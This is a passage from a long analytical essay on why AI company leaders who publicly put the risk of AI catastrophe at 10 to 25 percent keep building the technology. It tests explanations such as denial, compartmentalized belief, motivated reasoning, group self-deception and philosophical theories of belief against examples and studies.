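The sociologist Stanley Cohen grew up white in South Africa under apartheid. One winter night in the 1950s, when he was 12 or 13, he looked out of his window in Johannesburg and saw the old Zulu man his family had hired to guard the house rubbing his hands over a charcoal fire. Cohen was about to get into an over-warm bed, and he began to wonder why the man was outside while he was inside. In *States of Denial* (2001), he recalls that afterwards his awareness that something was deeply wrong would switch on or, more often, off without his intending it. He could go for weeks or months without noticing what was around him.

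Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say the event did not happen. In interpretive denial, they admit that something happened but give it a milder name, as officials do when they call torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, they accept the fact and its usual meaning but not the obligations that follow. A passenger who watches a mugging on the underground may know exactly what he is seeing but tell himself someone else will deal with it.

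Implicatory denial, in which a person accepts a fact but denies that it requires anything of her, is the only one of Cohen's categories that fits someone who openly states a high risk. An executive who publicly puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent is not in literal denial. She might slip into interpretive denial by talking of things "going badly" when she means that everyone dies, but not if she says plainly what the figure refers to.

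This description fits too many such people, though. Cohen accepts that the passenger may have a good excuse, because taking on a mugger can be stupid. He is harder on people who know what they should do, have the means to do it and would run no risk. An executive who says that others would build AI anyway is claiming that she lacks the means. She may have worked that out carefully, as the reasoned-choice view holds, or accepted it because it lets her keep her job. In either case she has thought about what she should do about the danger, and her belief is not idle. The compartment view is true of her only if she doesn't consider that question while she is working.

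Cohen's passenger also did nothing to bring the mugger onto the train, whereas an executive is helping to create the danger and can at least decide what her own company does next.

### Lifton's doubling

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed a much deeper division than Lewis's fragments, which were only sets of beliefs about a town. He interviewed former Nazi doctors to find out how people trained to heal could take part in mass murder. His answer in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986) was "doubling", in which the self divides into two working wholes, each able to act as if it were the entire person and each taking in a whole way of living in a place. In Lifton's account, a doctor's "Auschwitz self" allowed him to function in the camp, while his prior self allowed him to go on seeing himself as a humane physician, husband and father.

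According to Lifton, the doctor knew that he was selecting prisoners but did not interpret the selections as murder. In Cohen's terms this is interpretive denial, so it is a poor description of a leader who says plainly what the danger is.

Lifton thought that professionals might have a special capacity for doubling. He gave the example of psychiatrists in Vietnam who helped distressed soldiers become strong enough to return to combat, and who were confident that whatever a healer did must heal. He also described a physicist who is devoted to his family and hates violence, but develops a "nuclear-weapons self" that makes bombs and argues that the country needs them. This man may even recommend using the weapons in a limited war. Lifton argued that the physicist's decency at home helps him do this, because it lets him claim the same humanity for his work.

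Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen developed the comparison between Nazi doctors and weapons designers in *The Genocidal Mentality*. Its subjects include "nuclear numbing", a conditioning that leads people to think of nuclear war as natural. Kirkus Reviews reasonably called the comparison "overblown". The camp doctors were killing people in front of them, while a weapons designer may hope that nobody ever uses his bomb, and many AI researchers hope to cure diseases. Doubling may at most suggest how such people live with dangerous work, and it does not make them the moral equals of Nazi doctors. A published summary of the book also mentions simpler motives, such as a passion for solving problems and the race to build the atomic bomb before Germany did. Fear of a German bomb was reason enough for a physicist to work on an American one, without any doubling.

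Another objection is that doubling excuses people. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the earlier book, described the second self as the evil part, which allows the decent part "to remain guiltless". If the Auschwitz self did the killing, the husband and father seems blameless. Lifton replied, rightly, that people are always ethically responsible for such a bargain. A man who drinks until he can't judge the road is to blame for the crash because he did the drinking, and we can explain how the drinking led to the crash without forgiving him.

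The objection that nobody can test the theory is harder to answer. Lifton spoke to the doctors decades after the war, when they badly wanted to justify themselves. He reported in *Medicalized Killing in Auschwitz* (1982) that many of them talked about events as if they were a third person observing them. That might be evidence of a second self, or it might be how a guilty man talks to an interviewer. Lifton also believed that doubling is present to some degree in most lives, if not all. If so, finding it in a weapons physicist would not explain why he builds bombs while his equally divided neighbor teaches school. The fragmentation theories are a better basis for the compartment view because they require only that people sometimes fail to use what they know.

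### When the company does the separating

An organization can keep the belief apart from the work even if no individual does. In a hypothetical AI company, the head of safety believes there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Her job is to make each model as safe as she can before it ships, not to decide whether to build it. The head of product decides what to build and when, and he assumes that the safety team will tell him if something is wrong. He has never tried to estimate the chance of extinction, because the company employs other people to do that. Both act consistently with their beliefs, and if asked about the conflict between the company's warnings and its schedule, each could honestly say that it is the other department's responsibility.

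This arrangement differs from need-to-know secrecy because the head of product is free to read the safety team's reports, but none of his tasks require him to. Cohen noticed the same thing in governments, armies and professional bodies, which have unspoken arrangements for "strategic ignorance". He wrote that it can be convenient not to know exactly what your superiors or subordinates are doing.

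Lewis's explanation also applies to the imaginary company. He applied it to any body of information that contains contradictions, including data banks and encyclopedias as well as people's beliefs. Such a body stays usable as long as nobody draws conclusions from two conflicting fragments at once. The safety team's estimate and the product team's schedule are in different documents, and the conflict causes trouble only when somebody reads both and draws conclusions from them together.

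There are good reasons to give safety research to a separate team. The research takes specialists, just as infection control in a hospital takes nurses who know things that surgeons don't. A separate team may also find it easier to deliver bad news. But its findings need to be able to change the schedule, and OpenAI's pauses in training suggest that they can at that company, at least sometimes.

The division protects the staff better than it protects the chief executive, who receives both teams' reports. If she also gives the public warnings, she can't say that the risk is someone else's responsibility. She could still consider safety on Monday and the schedule on Thursday, but then she is keeping them apart herself, and the split is again within one mind.

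### Can the view be wrong?

A critic could object that the compartment view explains anything a leader might do. If she acts on her fear, the belief was active, and if she ignores it, the belief was idle. Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, makes this objection to the philosophical theories themselves. According to these theories, a person will act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. Norby argues that "active" only means that the belief is guiding what the person does, so the theories amount to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it.

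Norby's second argument applies directly to AI leaders. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were to keep the conversation moving. If acting on a claim in some situations were enough to believe it, I would believe the tooth is gold, which is absurd. Likewise, a chief executive who says "20 percent" in an interview and never acts on it elsewhere could sincerely believe the figure but keep that belief apart from her work. She could also be going along with the figure because it suits the occasion, as the strategic-talk view alleges.

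Egan defends fragmentation but concedes that a theorist who is free to assign a new set of beliefs to every piece of behavior can "explain" any behavior, and he calls the search for limits urgent. Elga and Rayo, who also defend it, recommend sorting situations finely enough to capture what the person does but coarsely enough to leave a pattern. In an executive's table, "deciding about products" is a reasonable row, but "deciding about products last Thursday, with the finance chief in the room" is too specific.

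Norby allows that a theory would have content if it specified in advance which conditions bring a belief into use, but he thinks it would then not need fragments. Defenders of the compartment view can accept this, because their view depends more on the conditions than on the word "fragment". Psychologists have found conditions of this kind in experts. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experts on bush fires to predict how the fires would spread. When the two main predictors pointed in opposite directions, the experts made large errors in one context and correct predictions in another, although the physical conditions were identical and both contexts belonged to their field. Novices' predictions did not depend on context in this way. Expertise evidently doesn't guarantee that people will use everything they know, and it may even help to divide their knowledge.

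If the view is true of an AI leader, her estimates and plans will shift with the setting and with reminders, which can be tested. Suppose she has publicly put the risk at 20 percent, and a colleague opens the next launch meeting by asking how much this model adds to that figure. If she has been compartmentalizing, the question should surprise her, like Egan's friend at the dead computer. She should hesitate, and perhaps ask for more tests or a later date. If she has made a reasoned choice, she will have already considered the question, so it should not change her plans. If motivated reasoning has distorted her estimate, she will probably have a fluent answer too, and one would have to examine the answer itself. If she has been talking strategically, she doesn't hold the belief, so being reminded of it should not affect what she wants to do. If she used the same figure in every setting and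 reminders of it did not change her plans, that would be strong evidence against the compartment view in her case.

It is also harder to keep a belief apart from one's work when people keep asking about it. Egan's friend was mistaken only for as long as it took to climb the stairs, and in 2019 Bengio could probably go for months without anyone asking him about extinction. But journalists ask the heads of the largest AI companies why they are building the technology they warn about, and they have answers. They are therefore unlikely to keep the belief completely separate, though an engineer who has never had to answer the question more plausibly could. Still, Egan points out that new information often changes only some of the beliefs that guide a person. An executive may have learned to discuss extinction in interviews without learning to think of it when she looks at a launch schedule, so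 she needs to be reminded of it while she is making the decision.

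## The view that motive bends the estimate

A chief executive whose fortune depends on AI has good reason to want it to be safe. If interests distort beliefs, hers should lower her estimate of the danger. Yet several of the people with the most to gain put the risk at 10, 20 or 25 percent, and anyone who thinks motive explains their conduct must first explain those figures.

Defenders of the motivated-estimate view reply that to keep working, a leader needs to believe that her company is more careful than its rivals, that the rivals can't be trusted and that nothing would improve if she stopped. She doesn't need a low figure, so she could estimate the 20 percent scrupulously and still be badly biased in all three beliefs.

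### A small error in the right place

The leader in the earlier example expects a 20 percent risk if her company continues and 21 percent if it stops. Suppose an impartial judge with the same evidence would say she underestimates by two points how much her company adds to the risk by pushing its rivals to move faster.

| | Risk if she continues | Risk if she stops | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
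| Her own estimate | 20 percent | 21 percent | Continue |
| The impartial judge's | 22 percent | 21 percent | Stop |

Her headline figure is only two percentage points too low, an error no interviewer would notice, but she makes the wrong decision. If catastrophe means extinction, she thinks she is preventing 80 million expected deaths when she is causing that many.

She would gain less by fooling herself about the overall danger. If she halved both of the judge's figures, she would get 11 percent for continuing and 10.5 percent for stopping, and would still have a reason to stop. A high figure may even suit her, because the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters that a careful company builds it.

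The high public estimates are therefore compatible with this view, though an unbiased leader could give the same ones. A biased leader would also pass most tests of sincerity. She would repeat her figures in private, defend her choice fluently and feel that she had reasoned her way to it. She would have done so, but with less scrutiny of her premises than if they had been unwelcome.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

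In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed a large body of experiments and concluded that people can't simply believe what they like. People who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a "dispassionate observer", and accept the conclusion only if they succeed.

The bias enters when a person looks for evidence. A student who wants to believe that he will do well at university remembers the exams he passed, and perhaps works out a theory about why people with his temperament succeed. What he remembers is true, and his theory may be plausible. He doesn't notice that he also knows things that point the other way, or that he would have thought of them if he had wanted the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

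In one experiment she describes, researchers led some people to think that being outgoing was good for them, and others to think that being reserved was. Extraverts and introverts both rated themselves as more outgoing when they thought it was an advantage, but the extraverts always rated themselves as much more outgoing than the introverts did. People's answers shifted toward what they wanted to believe, but what they remembered about themselves limited the shift.

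The limits are looser when the question is vague. Kunda cites research in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on precise ones. The tendency shrank when researchers told them which definition to use. Carefulness is a vague trait for an AI company. One company can point to the safety research it publishes, another to its tests before release and a third to how little harm its models have done, and each can conclude that it is the most careful. The other judgments a leader relies on are vaguer still, since nobody has seen what the remaining companies would do if one of the largest shut down.

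Clever people with ambiguous evidence therefore seem to have the most room to mislead themselves, because they can build a respectable case for almost anything. Kunda's review supports the claim about ambiguity better than the claim about cleverness. Clever people are also better at finding the flaws in their own case, if they look.

Wanting to be accurate does help. When people expect to justify their judgments to others, they usually reason more carefully and show less of several common biases. But Kunda reports that this expectation helps only if they have it before they see the evidence. Many AI leaders began defending their judgments to the public after they had founded or joined their companies, when they had already seen much of the evidence and drawn conclusions from it.

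Careful thought can also be biased. In another study in the review, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their expected date and remembered more about that person, but also liked that person better than the other two. An AI leader may likewise have thought about her company's effect on the world for longer than any of her critics and still judged it too favorably.

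### Workers who come to think the job is safe

Kunda explains how a motive can change a belief. In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens had already described how a person's own choice can supply the motive. *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an article from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, summarizes their argument. A worker takes a dangerous job because it pays more. Having chosen danger makes him uncomfortable, so he comes to believe that the job is safe. When he later has the chance to buy safety equipment, he doesn't, because he no longer thinks he needs it. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that there is a case for safety laws, because these workers misjudge what the equipment is worth to them.

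The worker in this model need only lean toward the more comfortable belief when doing so does him little harm, and he can do that without noticing. Bryan Caplan, who studied under Dickens, makes him sound more calculating than that when he writes on Econlib that the rational people in the model deliberately choose to be irrational.

In *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, Yang (2025) gives the example of a man offered work at a chemical plant during a slump. He thinks the chemical is as likely to be poisonous as harmless. He gains 2 points from a period of work if the chemical is harmless and loses 4 if it is poisonous, so on average he loses 1. He takes the job because he would lose 4 by being out of work. Then the economy recovers, and he can leave without losing any points. By his own estimate he should leave, and when he started he would have wanted his later self to do so.

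By then, however, he has spent months afraid of what he is breathing. He can ease the fear by deciding that the chemical is probably fine. If he lowers his estimate of the chance of poison below one in three, the job looks better than leaving and he stays, though he has learned nothing new about the chemical. Yang's model penalizes him for moving away from his honest estimate, and a single number measures how strongly he wants to reassure himself. If that number is zero, he keeps the estimate of one in two and quits.

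Yang's example leaves out the safety equipment, so suppose that after the recovery the man can buy a mask for 1 point that makes the chemical harmless. With the mask, the job is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point whatever the chemical is, so he should stay and wear it. Without the mask, if he puts the chance of poison at *p*, he expects 2 − 6*p* points. Going without the mask is better only if *p* is below one in six. If he has talked himself down to one in ten, he expects 1.4 points without the mask and decides it isn't worth buying. At the honest odds he will lose 1 point on average, so reassuring himself has left him 2 points worse off than if he had bought the mask.

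A leader who puts the risk at 20 percent still acknowledges the danger, but she may have come to believe that AI development is safer with her involved. Her equivalent of the worker's mask might be a later launch date, outside inspectors or an agreement with rivals, and if she overrates her own company's care, she will undervalue these protections. The worker breathes the chemical himself, whereas most of the harm from her mistake would fall on other people. Yang also notes that people tend to feel more dissonance about choices they made freely than about choices others made for them. If so, founders should be more prone to this bias than engineers whose employers moved them onto an AI project.

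Research on workers supports the model only in part. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, published in the American Economic Review, draws on findings that workers in more dangerous industries see their jobs as more dangerous, and that bad experiences make them more likely to quit. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies in which some workers judged their risks fairly accurately, while others, such as construction and railway workers, underestimated the dangers of routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks that were rare or had a bad reputation.

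Seabury and colleagues explain this second pattern by habit and memory, without appealing to motive. In one of their studies, 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms associated risk with disasters and major accidents more than with their everyday work. A leader who speaks gravely about extinction and treats the next training run as routine may be like these workers. If so, she has grown used to training runs, and her calm doesn't show that she is protecting her salary.

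### When denial spreads

The worker in the chemical plant deceives himself on his own. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) worked out when self-deception will spread through a group.

In Bénabou's model, several people work on a joint project and all see the same news about whether it is a good one. If the news is bad, each can accept it and stop work, or ignore it and carry on. People who ignore it can keep looking forward to success, but they waste effort on a project that will disappoint them. Bénabou gives everyone the same information so that nobody has a reason to copy the others in the belief that they know more.

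Each person's temptation to ignore the news depends on what the others do. Suppose a bad project is only a little less useful than a good one. If my colleagues ignore the news and keep working, I benefit from their work, so the truth is easier for me to face. But if a bad project does damage, as when a bank buys worthless loans, every colleague who carries on makes my future worse. The truth becomes more painful, so I am more tempted to ignore it, and if I carry on too, I make it more painful for them. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

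He also derives a condition for a group to be stable in either state. Let *q* be the chance that the project is good, *H* what a good project is worth to each person, *L* what a bad one is worth (a negative number), and *d* the share of each person's fortunes that depends on the others. The condition is

(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < *d*(−*L*).

If the project has a 90 percent chance of being good, and a good project gains 10 while a bad one loses 5, then the left side is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 and the right side is 5*d*. The condition therefore holds whenever *d*, the share of a person's fortunes that depends on the others, is more than 30 percent. If these people also have a moderate taste for hopeful thoughts, they could all face the bad news or all ignore it, and in neither case would anyone want to be the exception. A person who would never deceive himself if he worked alone may do so in such a group.

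Bénabou mentions that employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have sold at nearly any point, but most never did. People who were only pretending to believe in the company would have sold. He also shows that beliefs tend to spread from leaders to staff. A chief executive's mistakes hurt her staff much more than any one employee's mistakes hurt her, so they have more reason to share her delusions than she has to share theirs.

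Bénabou expects the worst cases in enterprises that use new and complex technology, usually make money but have a small chance of disaster, and are hard to leave. That sounds like an AI company, but he was writing about banks and NASA, and the application to an AI race that follows is not his.

The leaders of two rival companies might both learn that their safety methods are falling behind their models. If each expects the other to stop, the news is bearable, because both will stop and the danger will recede. If the first leader expects the second to carry on, accepting the news means accepting that a catastrophe is likely and that she can't prevent it. She would find it more comfortable to decide that the methods are good enough. If she does, and carries on, the second leader is in the same position. The argument applies to competitors as well as colleagues, because it requires only that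 each one's mistakes make things worse for the other.

A race also gives both leaders ordinary reasons to continue, such as keeping their customers, so their doing so is no evidence of denial. Their public warnings are evidence that they don't deny the overall danger. If they are denying anything, it is probably something narrower, such as the limits of their safety methods or how much they hurry each other.

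An enforceable agreement to slow down could provide better evidence. It would lower the chance of catastrophe but not change how dangerous any existing model is. If leaders began to describe their own models as more dangerous soon after signing, without any new test results, they had probably been avoiding evidence of the danger before.

### Moral disengagement

People may also protect their conscience without changing any estimate of risk. The psychologist Albert Bandura thought people usually keep to their moral standards because they would reproach themselves for breaking them. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways they switch off this self-reproach. For example, they may tell themselves the harm serves a worthy cause, give it a milder name, or say someone else is responsible. They may also compare the harm with something worse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a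 teaching page from the University of Texas, gives the example "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do."

Several statements by AI leaders resemble items on this list. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states appeals to a worthy cause. Musk's remark that he could not stop AI places the responsibility elsewhere, and his phrase "goes bad" is mild for an outcome that might include everyone's death. Altman, however, has accepted responsibility on the companies' behalf, at least in words.

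These resemblances prove very little, because good reasons often sound like the excuses Bandura lists. A surgeon who says that an operation might kill the patient, but that the disease certainly will, is appealing to a worthy cause and comparing the harm with something worse, but she is also giving an excellent reason to operate.

A leader would reveal more by accepting a reason only when it favored her. Suppose she defends her company by saying that someone else would build AI anyway, but is disgusted when a chip dealer defends selling to a dictator by saying that someone else would. Unless she can explain how the two cases differ, that argument probably isn't why she keeps building AI.

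### Interests on the other side

People who warn about AI for a living also have interests. A safety researcher's salary, grants and reputation would all suffer if the danger turned out to be small. FEE made a general version of this point against Akerlof and Dickens, who had noticed self-deception among workers but not in government. It argued that interest groups stir up anxiety about a problem and then offer themselves as the solution, while the agencies that deal with it gain staff and money. Critics of the warnings, including LeCun, have interests too. Even a writer with no company to protect would find it awkward to change his mind after years of telling readers that AI is overrated.

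Some people have interests that pull their estimates in both directions. The founder of an AI company that presents itself as the safe one has an interest in believing that AI is very dangerous and that her company makes it less so. If the danger were tiny, the company would lose much of its reason to exist, and if the company were adding to the danger, it would lose the rest. On this account, motive could have raised her estimate of the overall danger while biasing her comparison between continuing and stopping toward continuing.

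Executives with other businesses find other beliefs convenient. Huang's trust in market forces, for example, suits a company that sells the chips.

All this makes the motivated-estimate view hard to refute. Defenders who choose the interest after hearing the estimate can explain any estimate, attributing 25 percent to one interest and near zero to another. They need to say in advance which way a person's interests would push the estimate. Stronger tests would compare the same person's beliefs before and after acquiring the interest, or assign interests at random in an experiment.

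Even when leaders' beliefs clearly match their interests, motive may not be the cause. Motive could explain why Amodei, Altman and Musk each prefer their own company to the others, but so could selection. Someone who trusted Google to build AI safely would not have founded a company to compete with it. The people who run AI companies will therefore tend to overrate the good their companies do, even if motive changed none of their beliefs. The same is true of their staff, since those who decide that the work is harmful are more likely to leave.

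### Experts who differ for other reasons

Severin Field looked for causes of disagreement other than self-interest in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 experts took part. About two-thirds of them were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Participants said how well they knew certain ideas from machine learning and AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading one of four short passages chosen at random. These are the average ratings they gave four of the statements before reading a passage. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

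| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If commercial interest were the main cause of optimism, people in industry should be much more optimistic than academics. They were slightly more likely to say that the risks are overstated, but they were less dismissive than academics on the other three statements. On the first three of the four statements, the large gap was between safety researchers and everyone else. But academics may have their own interests in AI's reputation, and an engineer has much less at stake than a chief executive.

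Field suggests that many skeptics don't know the arguments. Of the experts, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. Of the experts who knew about "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

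It isn't clear whether the worry or the reading came first. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and some of the others may avoid the subject because they would rather not know. Reading a passage changed opinions little, if at all. When Field asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, one expert complained that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" were overtaking it. This complaint is about policy, and it could be true without the reading being wrong.

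The sample is also weak. About 90 percent of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. Only ten or so respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship program that supported the survey.

Ignorance can't explain the conduct of leaders who have discussed these arguments for years, but another of Field's findings may be more relevant to them. The experts' answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may be unable to control. Two executives who differ in this way could look at the same evidence and disagree widely about the risk without money influencing either of them.

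### Convenient beliefs can be true

FEE's article cited the fear of global warming as an example of crying wolf. FEE was right that environmental groups and government agencies stood to gain from that fear, but the planet kept warming. A reader who judged the claim by who profited from it would have been wrong about the climate.

An AI leader's argument deserves the same treatment. If she says her company makes the world safer because rivals copy its safety practices, we can ask whether rivals have copied them, and her shareholding has no bearing on the answer. Her interests matter when we have to take her word for something, just as a patient who takes a drug on his doctor's recommendation has reason to care whether the manufacturer pays the doctor. Nobody can measure how much one company speeds up its rivals, so the public has to take much of every leader's case on trust.

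It is fair to give a claim less weight when the person making it has a stake in it, but the stake isn't evidence that the claim is false. The doctor's fee doesn't show that the drug is harmful. Finding that a leader is biased would remove a reason for accepting the figures of 20 and 21 percent, but it would not show that the true figures are 22 and 21. Someone with no stake in any of the companies would then have to redo the estimate, and Kunda's review suggests telling that person, before she sees the evidence, that she will have to defend her answer.

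## Can someone believe a danger and not act on it?

A leader could estimate the risk at 20 percent without any bias and still run her company as if it were 2 percent. Critics would say she can't really believe her own figure. Whether they are right depends on what counts as believing something, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Saying it and living it

In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that when someone sincerely says one thing but acts as if the opposite were true, we have to choose whether speech or action determines what they believe. The choice seldom matters otherwise, because most people both say what they believe and act on it.

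Saul Kripke proposed that if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, he believes it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (not the sociologist who wrote about denial) defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one attends to it, "whether or not one is willing to act, speak, or reason accordingly". Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, quotes both and calls their position intellectualism. If they are right, an AI executive who reflects and feels sure that the risk is 20 percent believes it, whatever she does next.

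Other philosophers think that believing something also means acting and reacting as if it were true. In an earlier paper, *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel borrows Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so and objects when people deny it, and he also skates warily, shudders and imagines accidents. If he gave the warning and then practiced jumps in the middle of the pond, his friends would doubt that he believed it.

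### Neither quite believing nor quite failing to

Schwitzgebel's main example is an imaginary white philosophy professor named Juliet. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, and argues sincerely and often that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. A black student's excellent essay surprises her more than a white student's would, and she needs stronger evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

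Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. He calls hers an "in-between" case and compares her to his computer, which is stable except just after a print job. He can call the computer stable when his son wants to play games on a plane, but not when a friend wants to print her dissertation, and the most careful answer is to say when it crashes.

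An AI executive could be in between belief and disbelief in the same way. Suppose she defends her 20 percent estimate against skeptics, pays for safety research and sleeps badly after an alarming test. She also promises customers ten years of upgrades without worry, and feels only delight when a new model beats the last one. A journalist who wants to know which side she would take in a debate can say that she believes in the danger, but a regulator who wants to know whether that belief will slow her down needs to consider both kinds of behavior.

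This account allows excuses for not acting on a belief. Ryle's skater might believe the ice is thin but not warn the others because he would enjoy watching them fall in. Likewise, a leader who thinks stopping would raise the risk has an excuse for not closing her company. Schwitzgebel adds that excuses must have limits, since otherwise we could defend any claim about what anyone believes. The race with other companies may excuse the leader for continuing, but it doesn't excuse her for never wondering how much a launch adds to the danger.

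In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that Schwitzgebel describes Juliet's behavior without explaining it. On their view, believing something means storing a sentence-like mental representation of it. They think Juliet has stored two contradictory beliefs in separate places, and uses the egalitarian one when she speaks and plans and the racist one in her quick reactions. They argue that a tendency to behave in some way can't explain the behavior by itself, because something also has to activate the belief, just as something has to hit a fragile glass for it to break.

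They also argue that the form of a belief matters. In a 1950s experiment, people asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and more accurate than those asked for "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although the two piles are the same. An executive who has stored her belief as "AI could kill everyone" may likewise need an extra step to conclude that "launching in March makes that more likely", though she could do it if she tried.

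Schwitzgebel thinks that saying Juliet believes both things is confusing unless one adds when each belief shows. He is right that an observer needs that information to predict what she will do. But unlike him, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer an explanation for the pattern. Their account of Juliet needs some adjustment to fit the executive, who may not have stored any belief that AI is safe and may just have trouble retrieving her belief that it is dangerous.

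### The glass walkway

In March 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. A newspaper reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) argues that visitors who walk out to the center must believe the glass will hold, or they would not step onto it, but that they also "alieve" something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

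Gendler uses "alief" for a cluster of associations that a person's surroundings can set off automatically, typically an impression, a feeling and a readiness to move. When a visitor on a glass walkway sees the drop, she feels fear and an urge to retreat, whatever she believes about the glass. Gendler argues that the visitor isn't deceiving herself, since she readily says that the walkway is safe. She isn't in doubt either, because people who doubt that a floor will hold don't walk on it for fun. Nor has she forgotten that the glass is solid, because then she would do something much more dramatic than hesitate.

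The visitor believes she is safe, but her body is alarmed. An AI executive who warns of extinction has the opposite mismatch, because she believes there is danger but her habits stay calm. Nothing in a launch meeting looks dangerous, so her alief might be something like "Familiar room, good results, carry on."

That could explain why she feels no dread, but it explains poorly why she launches. A visitor's flinch is brief and involuntary, while a launch takes months of deliberate planning. Gendler says that her visitors would bet on the walkway being safe, and that their conduct as a whole fits what they say. An executive whose plans and bets all fitted a low risk would fail both of those tests of believing in the danger, even if she sincerely said she believed in it. Schwitzgebel accepts that the frightened visitor believes the glass is solid, because her reactions depart from that belief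 only in a narrow way. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims.

Gendler ties belief to judgment because she thinks judgments respond to evidence and aliefs don't. Marley-Payne replies that both respond to evidence imperfectly. A baseball fielder who sees the ball hit can run to the right place without being able to say where it will land. A meat eater may ignore everything he hears about cruelty to animals and then change his mind after visiting a slaughterhouse. In one experiment, basketball experts who had to analyze their reasons before predicting a game's result did worse than those who didn't.

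An engineer's calm may also be a response to evidence. If she has watched 200 training runs end without harm, she has learned something true about those 200 models. But she may be just as calm during the first run that produces a model nobody can control. Her stated estimate of the danger could be a better guide to that run than her calm, because in making the estimate she can consider arguments about things that haven't happened yet.

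### Credences that change with the setting

Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Kaipeng, has accepted the Stoic arguments that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom suggests that Kaipeng's confidence that death is not bad may change when he gets there, and describes two ways this could happen.

In the first, the person's information changes. Rowbottom writes *D*(*p* | *b*) for how confident someone is of *p* given background information *b*. Let *p* be "death is bad". Kaipeng's confidence in *p* might be 0.1 if he assumes that death is far off and 0.9 if he assumes it is near. He uses the first figure in the barracks and the second on the battlefield, where he learns that death is near. He had both dispositions all along, but people can't reliably discover their degrees of belief by looking inward, so he may not have known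 about the second and might sincerely have predicted that he would stay calm.

In the second, the information stays the same, but a mood or fear changes the figure. Rowbottom uses Schwitzgebel's example of Antonio, who is certain at the birth of a child that God is involved, but finds the idea foolish when the church gossips have invaded his house, though he has learned nothing about God in between.

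An AI leader's estimate of the risk has shifted only if she gives different answers to the same question. For example, she might put the overall risk from AI at 30 percent on the night she reads about an attack by AI agents and at 5 percent after a cheerful week with investors, though she has heard nothing new about safety. If she says 20 percent when thinking about machines far more capable than today's and 1 percent when looking at this spring's model and its test results, her estimate may not have shifted, since the first figure could be for AI as a whole and the second for a single model.

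If someone reminded such a leader of the danger at a launch meeting, she would not be embarrassed, though a leader who compartmentalizes might be. She would sincerely give a lower estimate of the danger than she gave before, and would see no conflict between that estimate and the launch.

Schwitzgebel objects that if beliefs shift in this way, we can't say what a person thinks overall, such as what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn. He adds that she can have a racist reaction at the same moment she sincerely judges the races equal. Rowbottom answers that her credence may stay the same for most of the day and change only when something triggers it. He also thinks fast swings would be hard to distinguish from a mixed state, and claims only that shifting may explain some of these cases.

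Rowbottom suggests describing what a moody person believes by the credence he has when calm. That works for Antonio, but a leader may be calmest at the office, where the danger seems remote. Her estimate there is not obviously better than one she makes while worried, since worry may prompt her to think about the problem.

### Heaven, ancestors and extinction

Many people also sincerely profess religious beliefs that they don't seem to live by. In *Meta-atheism*, Rey (2009) argues that many Western adults who know some science and say they believe in God are deceiving themselves, and that at some level they believe the claim is false. He distinguishes this from lying, because a liar consciously knows that he doesn't believe what he says.

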